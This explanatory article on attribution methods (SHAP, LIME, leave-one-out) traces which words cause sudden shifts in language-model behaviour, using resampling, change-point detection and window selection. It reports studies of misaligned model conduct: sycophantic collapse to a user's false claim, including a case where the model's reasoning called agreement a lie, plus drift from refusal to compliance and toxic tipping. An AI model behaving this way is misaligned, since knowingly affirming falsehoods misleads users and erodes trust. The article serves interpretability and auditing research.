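# SHAP and LIME token attribution for sudden changes in language model behaviour

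## Language models, sudden changes in behaviour, and input attribution

SHAP and LIME are methods for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. Both remove parts of the input, rerun the model on what is left, and use the changes in the output to score each part. For a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the parts are pieces of text. A piece's score is positive if its presence made the output more likely and negative if it made the output less likely.

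Such scores are attractive when a model's behaviour changes abruptly. A chatbot may reason soundly for several sentences and then go wrong, or refuse a request twice and grant it the third time. A developer fixing the fault or an auditor reconstructing the incident needs to know which words caused the change. Removal methods can help, but their results depend heavily on what the analyst measures and what counts as removal, because of how language models produce text.

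### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* gives the example "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which splits into eight tokens because "Krusty" and "Krab" take two each and the question mark takes one. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which for OpenAI's GPT-5 contains about 200,000. The model's *context* is the text it works from, which consists of any standing instructions, the user's messages and its own earlier replies. The model uses the context to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In the post's example, the most likely next token after the question is "No", at about 36%.

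To produce a whole reply, the software around the model picks one token, adds it to the context and runs the model again. This is called *autoregressive* generation, and each token depends on all the tokens before it. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) treats every step as a classification over the vocabulary, whose input grows by one token each time.

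The probability of a complete response follows from the chain rule of probability, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, take as their starting point. For a context x and a response made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ:

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If a three-token response has step probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its total probability is 0.36. The product shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. A hundred-token response with a probability of 0.9 at every step has a total probability of about 1 in 38,000. Researchers therefore prefer the *log-probability*, the natural logarithm of the probability, which is never above zero and turns the product into a sum. For the three tokens, the sum is −0.11 − 0.22 − 0.69 = −1.02.

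There are several ways to pick the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely one, while sampling draws at random according to the probabilities. In an example from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture slides, greedy decoding continues "The city of Paris is" with "the capital of France", while pure sampling, which occasionally draws very unlikely tokens, continues it with "accordion Tuesday gravel". Most systems also have a *temperature* setting, and the software divides the model's raw scores by this number before converting them into probabilities. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 at temperature 1, they have probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5, and 0.73 and 0.27 at temperature 2. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) includes a sample at temperature 3 in which a passage about a professor on the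 telephone soon turns into nonsense.

Two replies to the same context can differ by chance. An assistant that refuses on Monday and agrees on Tuesday, given identical text, may have been equally likely to do either on both days. For attribution, a change of behaviour therefore means a shift in the probabilities of different behaviours. For a behaviour with two outcomes, such as agreeing or refusing, a convenient scale for that shift is the *log-odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of agreeing. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, −3 a probability of about 0.05 and +3 about 0.95. The scale keeps differences visible near the extremes. Between log-odds of 3 and 6, the probability of agreeing rises only from about 0.95 to just under 1, but the odds of a refusal fall about twentyfold.

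### Changes within a response and between turns

A single token can sharply change a language model's likely final answer. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, a trivia question whose correct answer was the actress Robin Tunney. They took one written-out answer, cut it off at each token in turn, had the model complete it many times from each point, and counted the final answers. Robin Tunney was the most common answer until the 34th token. From there, almost all completions named another actress, Mia Sara. The decisive token is sometimes obvious. For example, a model that writes that the current year is 2021 instead of 2024 will go on to name Queen Elizabeth as the British head of state. In other cases, Bigelow and colleagues found that a choice as minor as "that" or "who" changed the likely answer.

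*Forking Fast* (2026) reports that with heavy resampling, the distribution of outcomes is smooth at almost every position and jumps only at a few forking points. With light resampling, noise also produces jumps, which are hard to tell from real ones by eye, so the paper uses statistical change-point detection to locate the real ones.

A model's behaviour can also change suddenly from one reply to the next. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a stubborn, mistaken user who argues with a chatbot for up to 25 turns, while a second model graded every reply from 4 (holds firmly to the correct position) down to 0 (asserts the user's claim as its own). In one conversation, the user believed that traffic lights sense the weight of cars. DeepSeek V4 Pro explained that the sensors detect metal electromagnetically. It still held that position firmly at turn 9, but at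 turn 12, after a blunt challenge, it agreed with the user. In its reasoning trace for that reply, the model identified agreement as a lie and planned a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. So the correct answer was still available to the model when it agreed with the user.

Language models often give in to a false premise over a long conversation. On 100 questions with a false premise, the share of conversations in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had given in rose from 25% by turn 5 to 65% by turn 25, and the share for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 51% to 97%. These figures include the few questions (2% for Terra and 6% for Gemini) on which the model lacked the correct answer from the start. They don't show whether every change was sudden, since a gradual change also crosses the threshold at some particular turn. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*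 (2026) contains a clear example of gradual change, a real 14-turn conversation in which a model moves progressively from refusal to compliance and finally to repetitive, degenerate text. An analyst who looks for a single token behind such a change will probably find one, but will be wrong to treat it as the cause.

Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* that methods designed to explain one model's output cannot explain a change between two versions of a model, for instance before and after further training.

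### Attribution by removal

The simplest way to find out whether a word mattered is to take it out and look again. In *leave-one-out*, the analyst fixes a score v for the behaviour, removes one unit of the text at a time, and records the difference:

importance of unit i = v(full text) − v(full text without unit i)

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased words from film reviews and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood that a model gave to the correct label, favourable or unfavourable. Words such as "masterpiece" and "dreadful" had the highest scores. Some words had negative scores, meaning that they made the correct label less likely. For example, "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" is praise, and erasing "bonehead" made the model more likely to label it correctly.

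In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) trace this reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two situations that are alike except for one circumstance. They show that 26 existing explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, rest on the same principle and differ only in how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they measure, and how they summarise the results.

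Leave-one-out can miss the influence of redundant text. If a user pleads with an assistant in two sentences, either of which would be enough to make it comply, removing one leaves the other in place. The score hardly changes, so both sentences appear irrelevant.

SHAP deals with this by testing each unit against many partial versions of the text as well as the full one. It averages the unit's contribution over all the orders in which the units could be added, which gives the Shapley value from game theory. The two pleas then share the credit, and the scores of all units add up to the difference between the model's output on the full text and its output with every unit removed.

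LIME makes many copies of the text, each with a random selection of units removed, and scores each copy with the language model. It then fits a simple linear model, the *surrogate*, to these scores, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Each unit's attribution is its coefficient in the surrogate.

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes it as a way to evaluate in advance a player's prospects in a game with several participants. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* to help people judge whether to trust a classifier. One of their test cases sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy, and LIME showed that it relied partly on words like "Posting" and "Host", which are unrelated to either topic. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach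 to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They showed that LIME and five other methods all express a prediction as a sum of contributions, one per feature, and proved that only Shapley values do so while satisfying three properties they considered desirable. The proof assumes a fixed rule that assigns a score to every subset of the features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that this rule still has to be chosen and that the choice matters.

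LIME and SHAP were designed for models with one fixed output. Ribeiro and colleagues explain the probability of a particular class, and Lundberg and Lee explain a single prediction. A language model fits this design at each step, because it chooses the next token from a fixed list. In the Krusty Krab post, for example, eight input tokens and a six-token reply give 48 scores, one for each pair. A whole reply fits much less well, because a refusal can be phrased in countless ways and an altered prompt may produce a reply with no counterpart to the original. On these grounds, *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) argues that Shapley values have no well-founded theory for open-ended generation. The objection is fair but limited, because the mathematics needs only a number for each altered text, such as the log-odds of agreeing. The theory gives the analyst no reason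 to prefer one such number to another.

### The procedure in five steps

In an invented example, a user asks an assistant to write a reference in a former landlord's name. The assistant declines, and declines again when the user repeats the request. The user then writes, "It's only a placeholder. She will replace it with her own," and the assistant agrees. An analyst trying to explain this change would proceed as follows.

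1. Find the change. Let the model answer many times at each point in the conversation, estimate the probability of agreement, and look for the jump.
2. Choose the window, meaning the stretch of text whose influence is to be measured. Everything outside it stays as it was.
3. Define the score and the removal rule. The score might be the log-odds of agreeing. The rule specifies what happens to a removed sentence: the analyst can delete it, mask it or put something neutral in its place.
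4. Compute the attributions. Leave-one-out needs one extra measurement per unit. For Shapley values, *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* puts the minimum at a couple of hundred calls to the model.
5. Check the result by editing the input. The Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes on attribution contain a simple example: if "France" scores highly in a prompt that leads to "Paris", change it to "Italy" and see whether the model now produces "Rome".

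The second step deserves more thought than it usually gets, because it determines whether the scores show which inputs the output depends on or which inputs account for the change.

In the landlord case, the final reply depends on the original request, because without it there would be nothing to agree to. An attribution over the whole conversation may well give the request the highest score. But the request was also in the context both times the assistant declined, so it cannot by itself explain why the third reply was different. Between the second and third replies, the model's parameters stayed the same and the context gained only the assistant's second refusal and the user's new message. The increase in the probability of agreement must therefore come from those two pieces of text or from how they combine with the earlier context.

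Suppose the log-odds of agreeing were −3 at the second refusal and +3 after the placeholder message. If the window covers only the added text, and removing a unit means deleting it, then removing every unit restores the conversation in which the assistant declined. The SHAP scores must then add up to 6, the size of the change. If the window covers the whole conversation, the scores add up to the difference in log-odds between the full conversation and an empty one, which has little to do with what happened at the third reply.

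Explaining a sudden change is easy to confuse with contrastive explanation, which *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) lists among the early attribution methods. A contrastive explanation identifies the tokens that led a model to prefer one prediction over another. It compares two possible outputs at one moment, and log-odds already include that comparison because they weigh agreeing against refusing. Explaining a change also requires comparing two moments. In the case of the two actresses, the answer "Mia Sara" depends on the question, the reasoning so far and the 34th token, but the question and the earlier reasoning were already in place when "Robin Tunney" was still the more likely answer, so they can't explain the change alone.

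## Finding where the behaviour changed and choosing the window

An attribution explains the model's output at one position in the text, so the analyst first has to know which position to choose. A transcript is a poor guide because it records only what the model happened to write. In the landlord case, it shows that the model agreed in its third reply, but not whether agreement was already likely when the user finished typing or became likely only a few words into the reply. To find out, the analyst has to estimate what else the model could have written from each point.

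### Resampling at every token

Bigelow and colleagues developed their experiment with the two actresses into a general method, Forking Paths Analysis. It starts from one response, the *base path*. At every position, the analyst takes up to ten candidate tokens to which the model assigned a probability of at least 5%. The analyst appends each candidate to the text before that position and has the model write the rest 30 times. A second language model then reads every completion and extracts the final answer.

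The answers give a distribution over outcomes for each candidate. Averaging these, weighted by the candidates' probabilities, gives the outcome distribution at position t:

outcomes at t = Σ P(w | text before t) × (outcomes after writing w at t), summed over the candidates w

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model writes "Mia" with probability 0.4 and "Robin" with probability 0.6, and that Mia Sara is the final answer in 90% of completions after "Mia" and 10% after "Robin". The expected share of completions that answer Mia Sara is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. Once "Mia" is in the text, the share is 0.9.

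In the real case, the response names Mia Sara at the 34th token as the American actress born on 19 June 1972, but she was born in 1967. The next step contains a second error, that she appeared in the film in question. The outcome had already collapsed by then, so an analyst who started from the second error would be looking too late in the text.

Bigelow and colleagues find such jumps automatically by reducing each outcome distribution to one number, its distance from the distribution at the start of the response. A Bayesian change-point model divides this series into segments, fits a straight line to each, and estimates how many breaks there are and where. The method reports a change when the odds in favour of at least one break exceed 9 to 1. It can miss a switch between two answers. If three answers are equally likely at the start, certainty about the first is exactly as far from the starting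 distribution as certainty about the second, so a switch between them leaves the series flat. An analyst studying a particular behaviour does better to track its probability directly.

The 2024 study applied the method to GPT-3.5, with 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Responses with at least one change point |
|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Simple yes-or-no reasoning puzzle | 0% |
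| StoryCloze | Write a short story with one of two given endings | 7% |
| GSM8k | Mathematical word problems, free answer | 27% |
| AQuA | Mathematical word problems, multiple choice | 30% |
| HotpotQA | Questions that require chaining several facts | 32% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions from many subjects | 43% |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% |

The model is long out of date, so we can learn little about current systems from these rates. The samples are also small, and zero out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. The spread does suggest that sudden changes are common in some kinds of text and rare in others, so an analyst shouldn't assume that a change point exists. A response without one doesn't show that the outcome was safe, either. On CoinFlip, Bigelow and colleagues estimated that the average chance of reaching the end without drawing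 a token that sharply shifts the outcome was only 0.20, even though the base paths had not gone through those tokens.

The same construction works for any behaviour that a program or a second model can score. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) applies it to a toxic reply to a request for a joke. It uses a toxicity score in place of the final answer and looks for the token at which the expected toxicity jumps.

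The main drawback is that this method uses about a million tokens for each response. Looking instead for positions where the next token was uncertain avoids generating the completions, but it can mislead. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) shows that the uncertainty may be between "company" and "company's", when nothing later depends on the choice.

### How much resampling is enough

*Forking Fast*, the 2026 successor, examines how much of this computation is necessary. It uses Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a reasoning model of the same size, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on 100 multiple-choice questions. The reference data contain 200 completions per candidate token, sampled at every token for the first model and every sentence for the second, and total 1.77 billion tokens.

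The random error in an outcome distribution falls as 1/√S, where S is the number of samples. If an outcome has a true probability of 0.5, an estimate from 30 independent completions has a standard error of about 0.09, and one from 200 completions about 0.035. With 30 samples, estimates at two neighbouring positions can therefore easily differ by 0.15 even when the true probability is the same. *Forking Fast* compared independent batches of completions and found that the error fell at almost exactly this rate.

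The paper's remedy is to divide the response into segments with change-point detection, then average the answer counts of nearby positions within each segment. Segmentation comes first because averaging across a fork blurs the jump. On one example, smoothing gave an error of 0.272 without segmentation and 0.009 with it. The error is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions and ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For Llama, with resampling at every token, smoothing made 30 samples about as accurate as 220 raw ones. *Forking Fast* reports that the change-point library ruptures silently replaces some user-defined fitting criteria with its default, which changes the results considerably.

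Resampling only every few tokens also saves computation, but it makes the results less precise at the forks, where the analyst most needs precision. With 30 samples per position, the error near forks rose from 0.067 with positions 4 tokens apart to 0.094 at 8 tokens and 0.159 at 16. It levelled off at wider spacings because the grid was, in effect, already too coarse to locate the fork.

The smoothing method helped near moderate forks, gave no gain near larger ones, and did slightly worse than the raw data at the largest, where the distribution moved by 0.20 or more. Analysts most often want to explain these largest changes, which are also the easiest to see without smoothing. A sensible plan is therefore to scan the response coarsely, find the interval in which the outcome moves, and resample every token there with a few hundred completions. *Forking Fast* tested only two 8-billion-parameter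 models, on multiple-choice questions and with fairly short continuations. Its square-root rule should carry over to other settings because it follows from independent sampling. Its claim that outcomes are smooth between a few forks is empirical and may not hold in an hour-long conversation.

### Detecting a change along a prompt or across turns

Sometimes the analyst suspects that behaviour depends on a quantity in the prompt, such as the size of a refund or the age of a patient. In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024), Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues adapted a method from physics to find the threshold at which behaviour changes. They gave models the prompt "T is larger than 42. True or False?" with different integers in place of T and sampled about 10,000 short outputs for each. For every candidate threshold, they pooled the outputs for the three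 integers below it and for the three above it, and measured how well an ideal classifier could tell the two pools apart. The measure is 0 if the pools are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, it stayed low except for a clear peak around 42. Models without instruction training showed no peak, because their answers did not depend on the comparison.

This approach needs no behaviour score chosen in advance, which makes it good at finding unexpected changes, but it is just as sensitive to unimportant ones. When the prompt was a bare number, the outputs of the Pythia models changed sharply between the prompts 2020 and 2021, probably because their vocabulary encodes numbers in that range as one token below 2021 and as two from 2021 upwards. The prompt therefore has a different number of tokens on either side of the change, which complicates attribution. Treating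 the whole number as one unit avoids the problem.

For conversations, the usual method is to score each reply and find the turn where the score falls. Tang and colleagues define the *collapse turn* as the first reply that asserts the user's false claim outright. They chose this strict criterion to avoid false alarms, but it marks the change late. On their scale, a reply that makes a conditional concession scores 2, and one that mostly validates the user scores 1. The correct position can also disappear from a reply before the model asserts the wrong one, so an analyst should look at the first decline as well as the collapse. *FIGS* (2026) makes a similar criticism of SYCON Bench, an earlier test that records when a model first abandons its stance, because a single label per reply misses accommodation that builds up without a change of side.

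The reliability of such scores depends on the behaviour. In the SPINE study, a human annotator agreed with the grading model on 88 of 100 turns about whether the tested model had collapsed. In *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how chatbots support people in crisis, clinicians agreed reasonably well on their grades for the last reply of a conversation (a kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but kappa was only about 0.03 when they labelled the same conversations turn by turn. The benchmark's developers withdrew their turn-by-turn analysis. If experts can't agree on the turn at which a conversation went wrong, an attribution for that turn explains noise in the grader's scores.

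The amount of context the grader receives also affects the result. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) scores each reply with only the user message before it. Changes in the score then reflect local behaviour, but the grader cannot detect when an innocent-looking reply is dangerous given something the user wrote earlier.

A reply may differ from the last one for reasons that have little to do with what the user wrote in between. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) finds that user pressure has an effect several times larger when the model is nearly undecided, and argues that any rate of changed answers needs a matched control. In the landlord case, the analyst can replace the placeholder message with a neutral one, such as a question about the length of the letter, and sample the reply many times with each version. Only a difference between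 the two agreement rates suggests that the message's content affected the reply.

### Where the window ends

A language model computes each token from the text before it, so nothing after the change point can have caused the change. If writing "Mia" shifts the outcome distribution, the shift first appears at the position after "Mia", so the window has to include "Mia". The earlier text may not explain why the model wrote "Mia", since sampling may have picked it by chance.

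A more common mistake is to end the window at the first visible sign of the new behaviour, when the outcome may have been settled long before. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured when the answer was settled in three models that write out their reasoning first. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, appended a phrase that forces an immediate answer, and recorded the model's confidence. This takes one extra model run per sentence, far fewer than full resampling. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest single rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so one sentence usually settled the answer. On average, that sentence came 43–68% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the task, and only 13–23% through in gemma-4-26B. Much of the remaining text still read like deliberation, with hedges and rechecks.

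To test whether the text after the decisive sentence mattered, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b. When they altered 20% of the numbers up to the decisive sentence, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered 20% of the numbers after it. When they altered 50%, the figures were 27% and 72%. The later text therefore has less influence than the earlier text, but still has some. The study kept only reasoning that raised the model's confidence substantially, which favours cases with a clear jump.

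Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, found a similar delay on a smaller scale. They asked Qwen3-4B questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and required a five-line response with the verdict at the end. At each token, they computed the log-odds of "yes" against "no" from the model's probabilities. The verdict appeared after roughly 40 to 50 tokens, but the log-odds settled in favour of it 17–31 tokens earlier on average, even when it was wrong.

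The paper also explains why resampling has to be random. With greedy decoding, restarting the model from any point in its own output reproduces the same ending, so the outcome appears settled from the first word.

Forcing an answer shows what the model would answer now, while letting it continue shows where it would end up. A model may give the wrong answer when interrupted and still correct itself when it continues. For a sudden change in the finished response, resampling is the better guide, but forcing an answer takes less compute and can help decide where to resample. Some researchers instead train a small classifier, or *probe*, to read the eventual answer from the model's internal activations. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) cautions that being able to read an answer early does not imply that the model currently prefers it.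 In that paper's tests, the model's own answer usually became stably correct only near the end of the reasoning.

For the landlord conversation, the analyst should resample from the end of the user's message and again after each sentence of the reply. If 90% of replies resampled from the end of the user's message agree, that is the change point and the window should leave out the reply. If 40% agree there and 95% agree after "Since this is only a draft", the window should also include that sentence of the reply.

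### Sudden changes with gradual causes

The text just before a change point is the obvious place to look for the cause, but influence can also build up over a long stretch and change the behaviour only when it passes a threshold. Suppose each of eight messages adds 1 to the log-odds of agreement, which start at −4. The probability of agreement goes from 0.02 through 0.05, 0.12, 0.27, 0.50, 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95 to 0.98. The fourth and fifth messages raise the probability most, although all eight add equally to the log-odds. If the model always gives its most likely answer, it refuses at first and then switches abruptly to agreeing.

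*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that as a prompt contains more examples of a behaviour, the evidence for it accumulates smoothly, somewhat more slowly than the number of examples, while the probability that the model shows it follows an S-shaped curve. Analysts should therefore plot the log-odds before calling a change sudden. The line will be fairly smooth if evidence accumulated steadily and will have a step if there was a single strong cause. Probabilities near 0 or 1 need large samples, since 50 completions can't distinguish a probability of 0.01 from one of 0.001.

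*Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) shows how the accumulation of tokens can flip the output within one response. It studies a single *attention head*, the component of a language model that combines information from earlier tokens. Each token is a vector, and the dot product of two vectors measures how strongly they match. The head averages the vectors of all tokens so far, giving more weight to those that more closely match the latest token. The next token is the one whose vector best matches this average.

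Their example has a neutral prompt token A, a token B for good content and a token D for bad content. The number of Bs that the head writes before it switches to D is

n\* = Σ (P·B − P·D) e^(P·B) / [(B·D − B·B) e^(B·B)], summed over the prompt tokens P and rounded up.

With their vectors, the prompt A gives B a lead of 0.196 over D. B matches D slightly better than it matches itself (0.710 against 0.672), so every B that the head writes reduces that lead by 0.074. Apart from a positive scaling factor, the lead is 0.122 after one B, 0.048 after two and −0.026 after three, so the output is A B B B D D D. An analyst who blames the token just before the switch will pick the third B, but the three Bs are identical and have the same effect, and removing any one of them makes B the next output again.

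This model leaves out almost everything in a real system. It has one head instead of many layers, no learned matrices in the basic version, no randomness, and one vector for each kind of content. A follow-up, *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), applied an approximate version of the formula to six small language models with 124 to 410 million parameters. It represented "good" and "bad" content by averaging the models' internal vectors for six phrases each, such as statements that the Earth is round or flat. The formula correctly predicted whether bad content would appear at once or after a delay in 16 of 18 cases. Always guessing "at once" would have been right in 13, only three fewer. The method also has trouble with negation, because the vectors for "The Earth is not flat" lie close to those for "The Earth is flat".

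Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, added a 12-billion-parameter model and reported 19 correct out of 21. They tested this result against a 50% chance of guessing right, but always guessing the same answer was right 72% of the time on the six small models. At that rate, 19 or more correct would occur by luck about 4% of the time. Most cases in the smaller test were immediate, so there is little evidence that the formula predicts delayed flips, where accumulation matters.

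The same paper also examined 207,443 chatbot replies from conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm, a corpus published with *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026). The odds that a reply was undesirable rose 4.7-fold with the share of undesirable content earlier in the conversation, and 2.7-fold if the user's previous message was undesirable. These two figures aren't directly comparable because an odds ratio depends on the units of its predictor. The length of the conversation had no clear effect. The results fit the idea that influence accumulates but don't establish it, because a conversation about a delusion will contain undesirable content early and late whether or not the early part causes the late part. The test also used message labels and did not measure the vectors in the formula.

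Other evidence suggests that the latest message matters more than earlier turns. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked how far models moved from their usual assistant character in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. They stayed close to it when helping with code or writing and moved away in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. The content of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variance in the model's position after it, and the researchers concluded that the position depended more on this message than on the model's previous position. However, the user's messages depended on the conversation so far, so earlier turns could still have had an indirect influence.

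Gradual drift takes several forms:

- In long coding sessions, *ContextEcho* (2026) found that models' tone and stated preferences shifted early. Shuffled text from the session and text from unrelated sessions produced comparable shifts, so the cause was the general kind of material in the context and no particular passage.
- Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate copies of themselves for 20 turns. The debates began alike and moved apart turn by turn, until each model reached its own characteristic style of response. Much of the movement therefore depends on which model is talking.
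- Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured how far models' predictions diverged from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, over conversations of about ten turns. The divergence levelled off, and reminders of the user's goal lowered it. For one model, the estimated resting level fell from 20.4 to 17.6. A missing reminder can therefore be part of the explanation for a change, and no method that removes text can give a score to a message that nobody sent.
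- Drift can also be temporary. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) labelled 4,338 replies from a voice assistant for older adults and found 214 episodes of drift, which lasted about two replies on average. In most types of session they were rare at the start and most frequent in the later middle.

### How far back the window reaches

To use a window that covers only the last message is to assume that this message caused the change. If earlier messages also contributed, the scores won't show it, because Shapley scores inside the window still add up to the whole change. In the example of the three Bs, a window with only the last B attributes the whole change to that B.

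To test whether the window is wide enough, the analyst can remove the older messages, keep any standing instructions, and repeat the resampling on both sides of the change point. If the jump is about as large as before, the older text contributed little and the window is wide enough. If the jump shrinks or disappears, the window has to reach further back. With the three Bs, removing the first two leaves B ahead by 0.122 and the switch disappears, so a one-token window fails the test. In real conversations, an abrupt cut can leave the remaining messages incoherent, so replacing the older text with a short neutral summary is a useful second check.

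Each token added to the window doubles the number of possible coalitions, so widening it token by token soon takes too much computation. It is more practical to start with coarse units over a long stretch and split only those whose removal changes the behaviour. Suppose a conversation has 40 messages, each with six sentences of 20 tokens, for a total of 4,800 tokens. The analyst first removes whole messages one at a time, which takes 40 measurements. If three messages matter, removing each of their sentences takes another 18, and if two of those sentences matter, removing each of their tokens takes another 40. The total is 98 measurements, compared with 4,800 for removing every token once.

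The first pass should also remove messages in blocks, such as the first ten. Where many messages push in the same direction, as in the coding sessions of *ContextEcho*, removing any one of them may have almost no effect, while removing ten has a large one. If a block matters but no single message in it does, the analyst should keep the block as one unit, because the data don't support finer scores.

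The opposite problem arises when one sentence in a message raises the probability of the behaviour and another lowers it by a similar amount. The message then scores near zero and drops out in the first pass. The longest messages, and those closest to the change point, are therefore worth splitting whatever their total score.

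## Turning the change into a number and removing tokens

After choosing the change point and the window, the analyst has to define the score and the rule for removing tokens. Either choice can change which tokens rank highest. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *scalarizer* for a function that converts text into a number.

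### Four ways to score a reply

In this table, x is the altered context, y° is the model's original reply, and ℓ is the length of that reply in tokens.

| Score | Formula | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher-forced | (1/ℓ) Σ ln P(token t of y°, given x and the tokens of y° before t) | The model's probability for every token of a supplied text |
| Contrastive log-odds | ln P(new behaviour, given x) − ln P(old behaviour, given x) | Probabilities for a few tokens, or for two written replies |
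| Classifier on fresh replies | ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of new replies that show the new behaviour | Text output and a classifier |
| Similarity | cos(e(y), e(y°)), where y is a new reply and e turns a text into a vector | Text output and an embedding model |

To compute the teacher-forced score, the analyst keeps the original reply fixed and places it after the altered context, and the model assigns a probability to each of the reply's tokens. This takes one run per altered context and no sampling. It works with open-weight models, but many commercial services return only text. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the version in Captum, Meta's open-source attribution library, which adds up the log-probabilities instead of averaging them. This doesn't affect the ranking because the reply's length never changes. The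 SHAP library returns the log-odds of each reply token as a separate score.

This score measures the effect on the exact wording of a reply, and the behaviour may determine only a small part of that wording. Suppose the assistant's letter for the landlord case is 100 tokens long and the window reaches back to the original request. Removing the placeholder sentence lowers the probability of the first word, "Sure", from 0.9 to 0.05. The other tokens keep their probabilities, because a text that starts with "Sure" continues as a letter anyway, so the average log-probability falls by 0.03. Removing the landlord's surname from the request lowers the probability of its first appearance in the letter from 0.95 to 0.001, and the average falls by 0.07. The surname therefore scores more than twice as high as the placeholder sentence, which turned a refusal into agreement.

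Effects on different parts of a reply can also cancel out. Miglani and colleagues gave a model the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include" and attributed the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking" to parts of the prompt. Palm Coast scored 1.08 for golf, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. A single score for all three hobbies would be −0.07, which would make the city look irrelevant although it had the largest influence on golf.

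If the analyst doesn't supply a reply, Captum generates one by greedy decoding, with a default limit of 25 new tokens. The generated reply may differ from the one in the transcript, or may end before the change occurs.

The simplest contrastive score uses only the first token of the reply. In the landlord case, the analyst could subtract the log-probability of "Sorry" from that of "Sure". Zhang and colleagues use a score of this kind, the log-odds of "yes" against "no". Captum can also compute such scores because it accepts custom functions of the model's output probabilities.

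The score also depends on wording. If removing a sentence changes the opening from "Sure" to "Of course", the score falls although the model still agrees. The opening "I" doesn't distinguish agreement from refusal, because both "I'd be happy to" and "I can't" start with it. Adding up the probabilities of several openings for each behaviour reduces the problem. The analyst can also compare two complete replies, such as the agreement and the refusal from the turn before. Either way, it is worth generating a few replies to some of the altered contexts to check that they match the score.

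Scoring fresh replies with a classifier measures the behaviour itself, whatever the wording. It also captures influence that passes through the model's own earlier words, which teacher forcing blocks (discussed in a later section). However, it requires generating a lot of text. Eight units have 256 coalitions, so 100 replies to each make 25,600 replies. *llmSHAP* (2025) shows that Shapley's guarantees can fail when the same coalition produces a different reply each time. Its remedy is to store each coalition's reply and reuse it, but the guarantees then hold only for that one set of random draws, so the scores may still be mostly noise.

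The classifier can also introduce error. *MaxShapley* (2025), which attributes a search assistant's answers to its sources, reports that attributions became less stable when a language model graded a complete new answer for every subset of sources. It links this to earlier findings that such graders are sensitive to wording, order and length. Its own method breaks the displayed answer into key points and grades how well each source supports them. This is more stable, but it measures which sources support the answer, and those may not be the sources that produced it.

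Some altered contexts lead to replies that show neither behaviour. For example, if the original request is removed, the assistant may ask which letter the user means. If the classifier counts this as not agreeing, every unit the conversation needs to make sense will look like a cause of agreement. Putting such replies in a third category and reporting its share for each coalition shows where this happens.

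### Similarity to the original reply

When only text is available, the SHAP library uses a second model to approximate the log-odds from the similarity between texts. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested several such scores, including the cosine similarity in the table and the log-odds that one reply implies the other. On summarisation and question answering, some gave explanations close to those based on the model's own log-probabilities.

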